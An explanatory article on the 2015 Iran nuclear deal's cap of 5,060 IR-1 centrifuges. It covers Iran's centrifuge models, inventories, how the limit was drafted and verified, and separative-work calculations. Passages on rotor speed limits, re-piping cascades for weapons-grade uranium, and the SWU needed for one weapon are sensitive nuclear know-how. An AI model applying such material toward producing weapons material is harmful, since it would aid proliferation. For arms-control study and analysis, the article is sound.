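# Counting centrifuges by model and enrichment capacity in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

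## Uranium centrifuges and the 2015 agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and wider access for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, the other parties lifted nuclear-related sanctions. For ten years, Iran could produce enriched uranium with no more than 5,060 gas centrifuges, all of them IR-1 models at its Natanz plant. The deal did not limit the total number of centrifuges of all models or how much enrichment Iran could do in a year.

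### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element with the same chemistry but slightly different weights. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, the heavier isotope. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope suited to fission, the splitting of atoms that powers both reactors and bombs. Enriching uranium raises the share of uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually means about 90 percent. These definitions are from *Iran's Centrifuges* (2021), an explainer by Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iranian weapons programmes.

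Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave the same chemically, so a centrifuge separates them by their small difference in weight. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into the rotor, a hollow cylinder that spins in a vacuum at very high speed. The spin pushes the gas outward, and the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate slightly more near the wall. The gas also circulates up and down the rotor, which increases the separation by carrying lighter gas to the top and heavier gas to the bottom. One pipe draws off the product, which is slightly richer in uranium-235, and another draws off the tails, which are slightly poorer in it.

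How well a centrifuge separates isotopes depends heavily on its speed. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the basic separation between the centre of the rotor and its wall as exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. Designers therefore want the fastest rotor they can get, but a rotor that spins too fast breaks apart. To a first approximation, the highest possible wall speed is √(σ/ρ), the square root of the material's tensile strength divided by its density, so strong, light materials are very important. A longer rotor also improves separation, but long rotors bend at certain speeds. One way to get them safely past those speeds is to build them from short sections connected by flexible joints called bellows.

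Even a good centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Wood and colleagues estimate that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in a centrifuge's product as in its tails. Turning natural uranium into weapons-grade material requires raising that ratio more than twelve-hundredfold. A rotor also holds only a few grams of gas and passes milligrams a second. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade. Machines connected in parallel form a stage, which increases the flow, and each further stage enriches the product of the one before. First-generation centrifuges need 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons-grade. At Natanz, a cascade of IR-1s contained 164 or 174 machines.

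Operators can switch a cascade from reactor-grade to weapons-grade uranium without rebuilding it. Because each machine holds so little gas, they can flush the cascade in less than an hour, and by feeding its reactor-grade product back in, they can begin making weapons-grade uranium within days. They can also re-pipe the machines into a longer, narrower cascade, which uses them more efficiently but may take weeks or months to set up. Inspectors may well notice either change, but detection is of limited use if the material is ready before other governments can respond. Capping the number of machines is a way to lengthen the time needed to produce it.

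Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from its declared plants and stocks. The standard unit of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU), expressed in kilograms, and analysts rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year.

### Iran's centrifuge models

Iran's first centrifuge was copied from a Pakistani machine, which was itself copied from a European design. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British-German-Dutch enrichment company, and took its designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to build two centrifuge models, the P-1 and the P-2. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) traces the P-1 to a Dutch design, the CNOR, and the P-2 to a German one, the G-2. Khan later sold designs and parts on the black market. Iran got its first blueprints and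 components in 1987, and more complete sets for both models in the mid-1990s.

The P-1 became the IR-1. From the P-2 Iran derived the IR-2m and the IR-4, and it went on to develop larger machines of its own. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), a tally as of the eve of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, covers ten models at Iran's declared plants. Several of the ten are variants or single test machines. The main ones are these:

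| Model | Generation | Origin | Rotor assembly | First fed with uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | First | Pakistan's P-1 | Aluminium rotors, steel bellows | Late 1990s |
| IR-2m | Second | Pakistan's P-2 | Carbon-fibre rotors, steel bellows | 2009 |
| IR-4 | Second | Pakistan's P-2 | Carbon fibre throughout | 2009 |
| IR-5 | None given | Iranian development | Carbon fibre (assumed) | 2013 |
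| IR-6 | Third | Iranian development | Carbon fibre, some metal bellows | 2013 |
| IR-8 | Fourth | Iranian development | Carbon fibre (assumed) | 2017 |
| IR-9 | Possibly fifth | Iranian development | Carbon fibre (assumed) | 2021 |

The steel is maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. "Assumed" means that nobody outside Iran has confirmed the material, and Iran Watch infers it from the programme's direction since the IR-4. The IR-6 shows the risk of relying too much on such inferences. Iran originally described its rotor assembly as entirely carbon fibre, but in January 2021 the IAEA found that Iran was making metal bellows for it.

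Centrifuge models after the IR-1 are collectively called advanced centrifuges. The division into generations mostly follows the usage of Iranian officials, and Voûte and Lincy think it makes technical sense because each generation introduced a new material or a larger machine. An IR-1 is about 2.1 metres tall with its casing and base. The IR-8 is nearly four metres tall, and Iranian journalists who saw the IR-9 in 2019 were told it was 5.5 metres. Later generations are not necessarily more reliable, because longer and faster rotors require more precise engineering, and several of these models had barely moved beyond testing at the time of the strikes.

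### What Iran had installed before the deal

The outside world learned of the Natanz site in August 2002, and Iran ran its first full cascade of 164 IR-1s there in the spring of 2006. The main Natanz plant held 656 IR-1s in February 2007 and more than 15,400 by August 2013, according to IAEA inventories compiled in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015). Iran opened a second, underground plant at Fordow, near Qom, in 2011.

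The best single source on Iran's centrifuges before the deal is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), which records what inspectors found that February. It does not include the number of centrifuges in the four working cascades at Fordow, so the figure of 700 below comes from *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center.

| Plant | Model | Installed | Enriching uranium |
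|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | IR-1 | 15,420 | 9,156 |
| Natanz, main plant | IR-2m | 1,008 | 0 |
| Natanz, pilot plant | IR-1 | 328 | 328 |
| Fordow | IR-1 | 2,710 | about 700 |
| Total | | 19,466 | about 10,200 |

So Iran had roughly 19,000 centrifuges, and nearly half of them stood idle. Every machine that was producing enriched uranium was an IR-1.

Published totals for this period vary because some include the IR-2m centrifuges and others list them separately. The Arms Control Association's *Bridging the Uranium-Enrichment Gap*, written during the negotiations, gives separate figures of about 18,000 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2m machines. The Iran Primer gives a combined total of about 19,000 centrifuges, most of them IR-1s. Both sources round the same inventory, so adding the IR-2m machines to the Iran Primer's total would count them twice.

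Iran had installed 180 IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz by February 2013. By that August it had installed all 1,008, in six complete cascades, and had done the preparatory work for twelve more cascades. The IR-2m machines increased the number of centrifuges in the country by more than five percent, but at each inventory from then until the autumn of 2015 the IAEA found that Iran had fed no uranium into any of them, so they did not add to the amount of uranium it was enriching.

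Neither total includes the research area of the Natanz pilot plant. In February 2015, that area held just under 400 machines of six models, including 164 IR-2m, 199 IR-4 and 13 IR-6. Iran ran uranium through many of these, singly and in cascades of various sizes, but recombined the product and tails afterward, so the tests left no enriched uranium. An installed centrifuge could therefore be idle, running without accumulating enriched uranium, or adding to the stockpile, and the total number of machines does not show how many were in each state.

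### The agreement and its dates

Iran and the six states concluded an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, on 24 November 2013. When it took effect on 20 January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. It had been enriching up to 20 percent, which it said was for research reactors. On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, the EU's foreign policy chief and Iran's foreign minister announced that the parties had settled the main parameters of a full agreement. The Arms Control Association's *News Analysis* reported at the time, from a White House summary, that Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium for ten years. The final text followed on 14 July 2015. Sanctions relief began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, after the IAEA had certified, among other things, that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according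 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016).

The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to breach the limits about a year later. As of December 2026, the limit on centrifuges is defunct. Older UN resolutions that came back into force in September 2025 prohibit Iranian enrichment altogether, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign ministry rejects those resolutions and maintains in its *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025) that every restriction lapsed in October 2025. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that talks with the United States on a new agreement have stalled.

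### What a limit can count

A limit on centrifuges can be defined in three ways. A model-specific count covers machines of one named type and excludes other types or limits them separately, as with the 5,060 IR-1s. A model-neutral count treats every centrifuge alike, as the figure of 19,000 does. A capacity ceiling caps the total amount that all the machines can produce, in SWU per year, regardless of model.

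Whether a limit counts centrifuges or enrichment capacity makes little difference in a plant that runs only one model, because output depends on the number of machines. It matters when the plant runs more than one. Suppose that in early 2015 Iran had shut down 1,000 of the IR-1s working at Natanz and started up 1,000 of its idle IR-2m machines. The number of working IR-1s would have fallen by 1,000 and the total number of working centrifuges would have stayed the same, but the plant's output would have risen, since an IR-2m does several times the work of an IR-1. Because holding one of these quantities steady can leave the others free to change, it matters which one a limit fixes.

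## How the 5,060-machine limit was written and checked

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) words the limit on working centrifuges differently in its main text and in Annex I, which contains the detailed nuclear measures. In paragraph 2 of the main text, Iran agreed to keep Natanz to a "total installed uranium enrichment capacity of 5060 IR-1 centrifuges". Read alone, the phrase could mean a limit on capacity, with the IR-1 as the unit of measurement. Iran could then have argued that a smaller number of IR-2m machines, doing the same work as 5,060 IR-1s, stayed within the limit.

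The relevant section of Annex I is headed "Enrichment capacity", but it limits the number of machines of one model. Paragraph 27 allows Iran "no more than 5060 IR-1 centrifuge machines" and gives no figure in separative work units (SWU) and no rate for converting a count of one model into a count of another. Paragraph 4 of the main text also bars Iran from making or assembling other centrifuges except where Annex I permits it, and paragraph 29 of the annex requires Iran to put the IR-2m machines in the main Natanz plant into storage.

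### The conditions in paragraph 27

The limit of 5,060 covers every IR-1 installed at the main plant, whether or not it is running. The 2013 interim deal had instead limited how many cascades could receive uranium. In February 2015 Iran had 90 IR-1 cascades at the plant, and the IAEA was using extra "containment and surveillance" (broadly, seals and cameras) to confirm that no more than 54 of them received uranium. The other 36 could stay in place. Under the 2015 limit, Iran had to remove idle machines as well. When the limit took effect on 16 January 2016, Iran was not enriching any uranium at the plant, but it still had to be down to 5,060 machines. Counting installed machines also makes an inspector's job easier, because reinstalling thousands of centrifuges takes time and is hard to hide, whereas someone can switch on an idle cascade after the inspector has left.

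The deal also limited the 5,060 machines to no more than 30 cascades "in their current configurations". JINSA's *Centrifuge Cascades and a Final Deal with Iran* (2014), a paper from a Washington think tank critical of the American negotiating position, argued during the talks that a negotiation over centrifuges was fundamentally one over cascades. If the deal had limited only the number of machines, Iran could have kept its 5,060 IR-1s and re-piped them into the longer, narrower cascades that suit weapons-grade uranium. It could also have joined cascades in pairs to reach higher enrichment more efficiently, as it had done elsewhere before the interim deal.

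Annex I does not define "configuration", so the parties could have disagreed about small changes to the piping. In practice, the IAEA used the layout of the operating units on the date of the agreement as its reference.

The words "currently operating units" determined which cascades Iran could keep. Iran had planned eight units of 18 cascades each, or about 25,000 centrifuges, for Hall A, the plant's first production hall. By early 2015, according to the IAEA, five units held IR-1s, one held IR-2m machines, and two held no centrifuges, although Iran had finished preparing them for 36 more IR-1 cascades. Under paragraph 27, Iran could not install its 5,060 permitted centrifuges in the two empty units, or shut down its working units and keep idle ones instead.

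Paragraph 27 also names a single plant. Without that condition, the 328 IR-1s producing enriched uranium at the Natanz pilot plant might have fallen outside the limit, since they were in a different facility. Iran had to remove one of the pilot plant's two IR-1 cascades and could leave the other in place only after taking out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran also could not avoid paragraph 27 by building a new plant elsewhere, because paragraph 31 restricted all centrifuge installation for 15 years to the locations and activities named in the deal.

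The limit was to last ten years. Annex I counts its periods from Implementation Day unless it specifies otherwise, so the limit would have expired on 16 January 2026. The IAEA was to monitor stored centrifuges for 15 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20, so inspectors would still have had a record of Iran's machines after the limit on working ones expired.

### Why the number is 5,060

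The figure looks oddly precise, but it corresponds to 30 complete cascades. Cascades at the main Natanz plant originally had 164 machines each, and by November 2011, according to the IAEA, Iran had enlarged 15 of them to 174. The mix of sizes among the 30 permitted cascades follows by calculation. Thirty cascades of 164 would contain 4,920 machines, which is 140 short of the limit. Each larger cascade adds ten, so 14 of the 30 must be large:

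(16 × 164) + (14 × 174) = 2,624 + 2,436 = 5,060

The same method works for the IAEA's inventory of February 2015. The last two columns of the table below are calculated on the assumption that every cascade was one of the two sizes.

| IR-1s at the main Natanz plant | Cascades | Machines | Cascades of 164 | Cascades of 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, February 2015 | 90 | 15,420 | 24 | 66 |
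| Working, February 2015 | 54 | 9,156 | 24 | 30 |
| Idle, February 2015 | 36 | 6,264 | 0 | 36 |
| Allowed under the deal | 30 | 5,060 | 16 | 14 |

The idle cascades help check the assumption. Subtracting the working machines from the installed ones leaves 6,264, or exactly 36 cascades of 174 machines each.

To comply, Iran had to remove 10,360 IR-1s from the main plant. Most of these were idle, but 4,096 had been enriching uranium, so the limit cut the number of working machines there by about 45 percent. The often-quoted total of 6,104 centrifuges includes the 1,044 IR-1s that Iran could keep at Fordow, in six cascades of 174. Those machines were not allowed to enrich uranium and had to stand idle, spin empty or separate isotopes of other elements.

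### A closed list of models

The negotiators listed the other models Iran could test, because a limit that mentioned only IR-1s would not have covered machines with a different name. Under paragraph 32 of Annex I, Iran's research with uranium could involve only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 for ten years, and that research could not add to its stock of enriched uranium. Iran could also do mechanical tests, without uranium, on one or two machines at a time of those four models and of the IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7. The paragraph restricts Iran to building or testing "only those gas centrifuges specified in this JCPOA".

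Together with the IR-1, that makes eight models. A ninth would have violated the deal from the first prototype, even if it never held any uranium. A limit that counted only IR-1s would not have covered it. The list also made it harder to get around the limit by renaming a machine, particularly since the parties had to agree on a technical description of each model before the deal took effect.

Iran had a way to add to the list. Paragraph 43 allowed it to keep designing new centrifuges on computers, but for ten years Iran needed approval from the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, before it could build a prototype for mechanical testing. The deal offered no similar route for enrichment methods that don't use centrifuges, such as those using lasers or electromagnets. Under paragraph 81, Iran gave up work on all of them for ten years.

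In November 2019, after it had stopped observing these restrictions, Iran declared 15 types of centrifuge at the Natanz pilot plant. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2020) lists them. Seven, including the IR-3, the IR-s and the IR-9, were not among the eight on the deal's list.

### Storage and replacement

Iran could keep the centrifuges it removed, but paragraph 29 required it to store them in Hall B, the second production hall of the main Natanz plant, which had never been fitted out and contained no centrifuges in early 2015. Iran also had to remove the surrounding equipment, including pipework, valves, pressure sensors and the frequency inverters that control rotor speed.

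In the autumn of 2014, American officials had reportedly considered letting Iran leave its centrifuges in place and only disconnect the pipes between them. JINSA asked non-proliferation experts how long it would take Iran to reconnect the pipes, and their estimates ranged from several days to several months, partly because Iran had never done it on that scale. The final text avoided this uncertainty, at least for the production hall, by requiring Iran to remove both the machines and the pipes. The centrifuges stayed in the country and Iran could in principle reinstall them, so the IAEA had to monitor the storage site as well as the hall.

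Iran also needed some of the stored machines as spares, because centrifuges break. If Iran had been free to replace a broken IR-1 with any model, it could have upgraded the plant one breakdown at a time while the total stayed at 5,060. Paragraph 29.1 therefore required one-for-one replacement with another IR-1. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed or was damaged before Iran took it out. This made it harder for Iran to declare working machines broken and remove them from the hall. Under paragraph 70, inspectors also monitored the store to make sure that centrifuges left it only as replacements.

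Paragraph 62 allowed Iran to resume making IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500 or below. Even then, it could make no more per month than the average number that broke, and it could not build the stock back up beyond 500.

This restriction was never likely to matter much. Based on the February 2015 inventory, Iran would have had about 12,000 IR-1s in storage after the required cuts. The IAEA's quarterly report of February 2018 recorded 20 withdrawals to replace broken machines, and its report of September 2020 recorded 104. Even at the higher rate, the stock would have taken more than 25 years to fall to 500 if all the spares worked. In practice, the paragraph amounted to a ban on making IR-1s for the life of the limit.

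### How inspectors checked the count

Paragraph 71 gave inspectors regular access to the Natanz buildings for 15 years, including daily access on request. According to JINSA, the usual arrangements allowed only four to twelve unannounced visits to a cascade hall per year, which might have given Iran time to rearrange its cascades between visits. Iran also agreed to increase the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months, and to give them long-term visas and working space at nuclear sites.

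JINSA noted that the IAEA's cameras covered the points where uranium entered and left a cascade but not the pipes inside it. Inspectors therefore had to visit in person to check that the 30 cascades still had their original configurations.

Between visits, inspectors relied on electronic seals and on-line monitors, which automatically sent their status and readings to the IAEA's working space at each site. The monitors measured the uranium's enrichment level. They did not count centrifuges, but they could detect enrichment above the permitted level, which would be one sign that Iran was using its cascades differently.

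Even a perfect count at Natanz would have missed centrifuges elsewhere. The deal addressed this mainly by tracking components. Under paragraph 80, Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing machines, and inspectors could number and count them. Iran also had to declare the equipment it used to make these parts, such as the flow-forming machines that shape metal tubes and the filament-winding machines that make carbon-fibre ones. The IAEA then monitored this equipment continuously. To build a secret plant, Iran would have needed an undeclared supply of rotors as well as an undeclared building.

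If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared location, it could ask for access, but this was much slower than getting into Natanz. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or a vote of five of its eight members, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. The total of 24 days would be long enough to move some equipment, which is one reason monitoring components was so important.

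The IAEA's figures for Fordow show how closely inspectors could track individual machines. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2018) lists 1,020 IR-1s in the plant's six cascades, five in a small research layout, one in a single test position and 18 in storage on site. These add up to 1,044, the permitted number. The agency estimated that all its work under the deal, together with the broader inspections Iran accepted at the same time, cost €9.2 million a year.

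### What the inspectors found

Iran began removing centrifuges after the parties formally adopted the deal on 18 October 2015. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports an early tally by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that analyses IAEA data. By its count, Iran had already removed 4,112 IR-1s from Hall A, at about 147 a day. That was around 40 percent of the number it had to remove. Iran started with centrifuges that had not been enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*.

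The IAEA certified the result on 16 January 2016. In *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the agency's director general confirmed that the main plant had no more than 5,060 IR-1s in no more than 30 cascades, that the surplus machines were in Hall B under continuous monitoring, and that Iran had more than 500 spares and was not making new ones. Iran resumed enrichment at the plant a week later.

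After that, the agency reported every quarter. The first of these reports, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) of 26 February, found 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades and every stored machine still in storage. The agency's finding on the cap was the same in February 2018. In August 2018, three months after the United States left the deal, the IAEA (2018) again found no more than 5,060, in their original configurations. The quarterly reports covered machine numbers, enrichment levels and the uranium stockpile. They did not estimate how much separative work the plant was doing, and inspectors did not need to, since the deal had no limit in SWU.

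The IAEA first signalled a possible problem with Iran's centrifuges in 2019, and the problem concerned research machines. The agency had previously said that Iran's research used centrifuges "within the limits defined in the JCPOA". It now wrote only that Iran was using centrifuges "specified in the JCPOA", and noted in a footnote that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Iran’s centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog* reported the change as a sign of a possible violation. The new wording suggested that the models were still on the permitted list but Iran might have too many of one model.

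In July 2019 Iran openly exceeded two of the deal's other limits, the 300 kg cap on its stockpile and the 3.67 percent cap on enrichment. It kept to the 5,060-machine limit in paragraph 27 for much longer. In September 2020 the IAEA found that Iran was still using no more than 5,060 IR-1s in the original 30 cascades at the main Natanz plant. By then Iran was also breaching other clauses by enriching uranium at Fordow and accumulating enriched uranium from advanced models at the pilot plant.

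Iran has blocked all monitoring specific to the deal since February 2021, including the inspections that produced these figures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

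## Measuring enrichment in separative work units

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much enriching a plant has done. The mass of uranium the plant produces is a poor guide to this, because the same machines can enrich a lot of uranium slightly or a little uranium a great deal in the same time. The SWU makes these two jobs comparable by accounting for how much uranium goes in and comes out, how rich the product is, and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails.

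### The formula

For a whole plant or a single centrifuge, call the mass of the uranium going in (the feed) F, the mass of the product P and the mass of the tails T. Call the fraction of uranium-235 in each xf, xp and xt. Almost no uranium disappears along the way, so both the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must balance:

F = P + T

F·xf = P·xp + T·xt

Together these fix how much feed a given product requires: F = P × (xp − xt)/(xf − xt).

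The next ingredient is the value function, which assigns a number to uranium of any concentration x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Separative work is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

If the masses are in kilograms of uranium, the result is in SWU, and if they are in kilograms per year, it is a capacity in SWU per year. Some sources use the mass of uranium hexafluoride instead, which makes every figure about 48 percent larger because uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the compound's weight.

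"Value" here measures how thoroughly the two isotopes have separated, whichever one predominates, and is unrelated to price. The function is zero for an even mixture and rises without limit as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Tails with 0.3 percent uranium-235 therefore have a higher value (5.77) than natural uranium (4.87), although they are less useful.

### Why separative work adds up

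The British physicist Paul Dirac introduced the idea of separative work in 1941. In *Separation Theory*, Barzashka and Oelrich explain that a fair measure of a machine should not depend on the concentration of its feed. The rise in enrichment does depend on it. A centrifuge running on a pure isotope separates nothing, even though it is working exactly as it would on a mixture.

Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, shows how this requirement leads to the value function. For a machine that separates only slightly, separative work is approximately

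½ · F · θ(1 − θ) · (xp − xt)² · V″(xf)

where θ is the share of the feed that leaves as product and V″ is the second derivative of V. The gap between product and tails, xp − xt, is proportional to xf(1 − xf), so it shrinks towards zero as the feed approaches purity. For the concentration to cancel out, V″(x) must equal 1/[x(1 − x)]². Integrating that twice gives the value function. The two constants of integration don't matter, because the mass balance cancels them.

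The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls derived the same function in 1942 by a more obscure method that involved counting pairs of unlike molecules. Bernstein (2009) objects in *SWU for U and Me* that a centrifuge acts on individual molecules, not pairs. This objection does not undermine the unit, because Glaser's derivation doesn't use pairs.

A centrifuge does about the same separative work in a year whether it receives natural uranium or uranium at 20 percent. An analyst can therefore add up the capacities of the machines in a cascade, the cascades in a plant and the plants in a country, even if the machines are different models. The sum holds as long as the operator doesn't mix streams of different concentrations, which undoes some of the separation. Blending a kilogram of 3 percent uranium with a kilogram of 0.25 percent tails wastes about 1.3 SWU.

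Despite the word "work", a SWU measures the amount of separation achieved, not the energy used. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the electricity needed for one SWU at about 50 kilowatt-hours in a modern centrifuge plant and about 2,500 in a gaseous diffusion plant, an older type that forces the gas through porous barriers.

### The work needed for one weapon

The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon, a significant quantity, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 90 percent enrichment, that means 27.8 kg of uranium. Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent and the tails contain 0.3 percent. The mass balance gives:

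F = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) = 6,067.3 kg

T = 6,067.3 − 27.8 = 6,039.5 kg

The three values are V(0.90) = 1.7578, V(0.003) = 5.7713 and V(0.00711) = 4.8689, so:

SWU = (27.8 × 1.7578) + (6,039.5 × 5.7713) − (6,067.3 × 4.8689)

= 49 + 34,856 − 29,541 = 5,364

Barzashka and Oelrich give the same result, rounded to 5,360. The weapons-grade product accounts for only 49 units of the output's value. Nearly all the rest is in the six tonnes of tails, because making a small amount of highly enriched uranium requires removing uranium-235 from a very large amount of uranium that contains little of it.

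With tails of 0.4 percent, the same product takes 4,738 SWU. This agrees with a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen-bomb test. The Washington Institute published the spreadsheet and gives its result as 170.42 SWU per kilogram. The often-cited "about 5,000 SWU" for a weapon is a round number between the two cases.

Raising the tails from 0.3 to 0.4 percent saves 626 SWU but uses another 1,942 kg of natural uranium. An operator short of centrifuges or time can therefore get more product from the same machines by using more uranium. The effect is larger when the feed is already enriched. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant large enough to fuel one power reactor, but fed with 3.3 percent enriched uranium instead of natural uranium. In a year it could produce enough uranium for 52 weapons with 0.3 percent tails, or 85 with 1.2 percent tails.

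### Most of the work comes early

The table below splits the same job at 3.67 percent, the highest enrichment the 2015 deal allowed, and at 20 percent, the level Iran had reached before the interim deal. The calculation assumes the same tails concentration at every step.

| Step | Uranium left at the end (0.3% tails) | SWU with 0.3% tails | Share of the work | SWU with 0.4% tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
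| Natural to 3.67% | 740 kg | 3,450 | 64% | 2,980 |
| 3.67% to 20% | 127 kg | 1,400 | 26% | 1,270 |
| 20% to 90% | 27.8 kg | 510 | 10% | 490 |
| Total | | 5,360 | | 4,740 |

With 0.4 percent tails, the shares are almost the same. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons-grade, and enriching it to 20 percent takes nine-tenths.

The first step takes more work than the last because the plant has to process far more material. In the first step it removes more than 5,300 kg of the original 6,067 kg, almost all of it uranium-238. In the last step it removes only about 99 kg. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, makes the same calculation for reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent and weapon material enriched to 93 percent, and finds that 71 percent of the work goes into making the fuel.

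### What a power reactor needs

Fueling a power reactor takes far more separative work than enriching uranium for a bomb, because a reactor burns tonnes of fuel. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker 1990), a training manual for IAEA inspectors, gives a rule of thumb of 100,000 SWU to fuel a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate 109,000 SWU, for about 27,500 kg of uranium enriched to 3.3 percent. Older estimates generally fall between 100,000 and 120,000 SWU.

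Reactors now use more highly enriched fuel, and the World Nuclear Association's current figure is about 140,000 SWU. Holdren's figure is 146,000 SWU for 20,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent.

Enriching one reactor's annual fuel therefore takes as much separative work as enriching the uranium for 20 to 27 weapons. This makes it hard to choose a capacity limit that allows fuel production but restricts weapons production. A plant that could fuel a single large reactor could, in principle, make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb every two or three weeks. If its capacity were limited to 5,000 SWU a year, it would need at least two decades to produce one year's fuel.

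### What sets one machine's output

Dirac also worked out the most separative work any centrifuge could do. The limit is

δU(max) = (π/2) · L · ρD · (ΔM·v²/2RT)²

where L is the length of the rotor, v the speed of its wall, ΔM the difference in molecular weight (0.003 kg per mole) and R the gas constant. T in this formula is the temperature of the gas, not the mass of the tails. The term ρD is the density of the gas multiplied by its diffusion coefficient, and for uranium hexafluoride it stays close to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ kg per metre per second.

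The P-1, the centrifuge on which the IR-1 was based, has a rotor about 1.8 metres long, a wall speed of about 320 metres per second and gas at about 320 kelvin. With these values, the term in brackets is 0.0577 and the whole expression is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ kg of uranium hexafluoride per second. That is 4.4 SWU per year, counting only the uranium.

Glaser uses an analytical model from the 1980s to compare this limit with what a well-run machine might achieve. The machines are hypothetical, though the first two resemble the P-1 and P-2.

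| Machine | Wall speed | Rotor length | Dirac's limit (SWU/year) | Estimated output (SWU/year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 type | 320 m/s | 1.8 m | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| P-2 type | 485 m/s | 1.0 m | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Advanced | 600 m/s | 2.0 m | 60.7 | 20.6 |
| More advanced | 750 m/s | 5.0 m | 370 | 97 |

Glaser lists the limit for the P-1 as 5.0, but the 56 percent efficiency in the same table implies 4.4, which matches the formula.

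In theory, a centrifuge's output rises with the fourth power of its wall speed, because the difference in concentration grows with the square of the speed and separative work grows with the square of that difference. Increasing the speed from 320 to 485 metres per second would therefore multiply output by 5.3.

Real machines gain less from higher speeds. At very high speeds the gas crowds against the wall and the middle of the rotor is almost empty, so less of the rotor's width contributes to the separation. Operators can't make up for this by pumping in more gas, because under too much pressure uranium hexafluoride turns solid at the wall and unbalances the rotor. Bogovalov, Borman and colleagues (2017), in *Dependence of the separative power of an optimised Iguassu gas centrifuge*, simulated a one-metre rotor and adjusted seven settings, including gas pressure and feed rate, to maximise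 its output at each speed. Output rose with speed to the power of 2.6. When they held the pressure fixed, as happens in practice, the exponent fell to about 2, which matches measurements on Russian centrifuges. Even with an exponent of 2, going from 320 to 485 metres per second more than doubles a machine's output.

The limit is directly proportional to the rotor's length. The rotor's diameter doesn't appear in Dirac's formula and has only a weak effect in the Russian measurements.

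Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, reduced the calculation of a centrifuge's output to an equation that requires only the rotor's length (L) and speed (v). Bogovalov and colleagues give it as v²L/33,000, multiplied by an efficiency that varies from 0.4 to 1.2 depending on the design. Two machines of the same length and speed could differ threefold in output, so an outsider who knows both values can only roughly estimate it.

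The flow of gas is the one factor an operator can change from day to day. A higher feed rate moves more uranium through the machine but gives the isotopes less time to separate. A centrifuge with no feed and no withdrawals achieves its greatest separation but produces nothing. Operators still have considerable latitude in setting the feed rate. In Glaser's model, halving the feed of a P-1-type machine from 10 to 5 milligrams per second lowers its output only from 2.5 to about 2.3 SWU a year.

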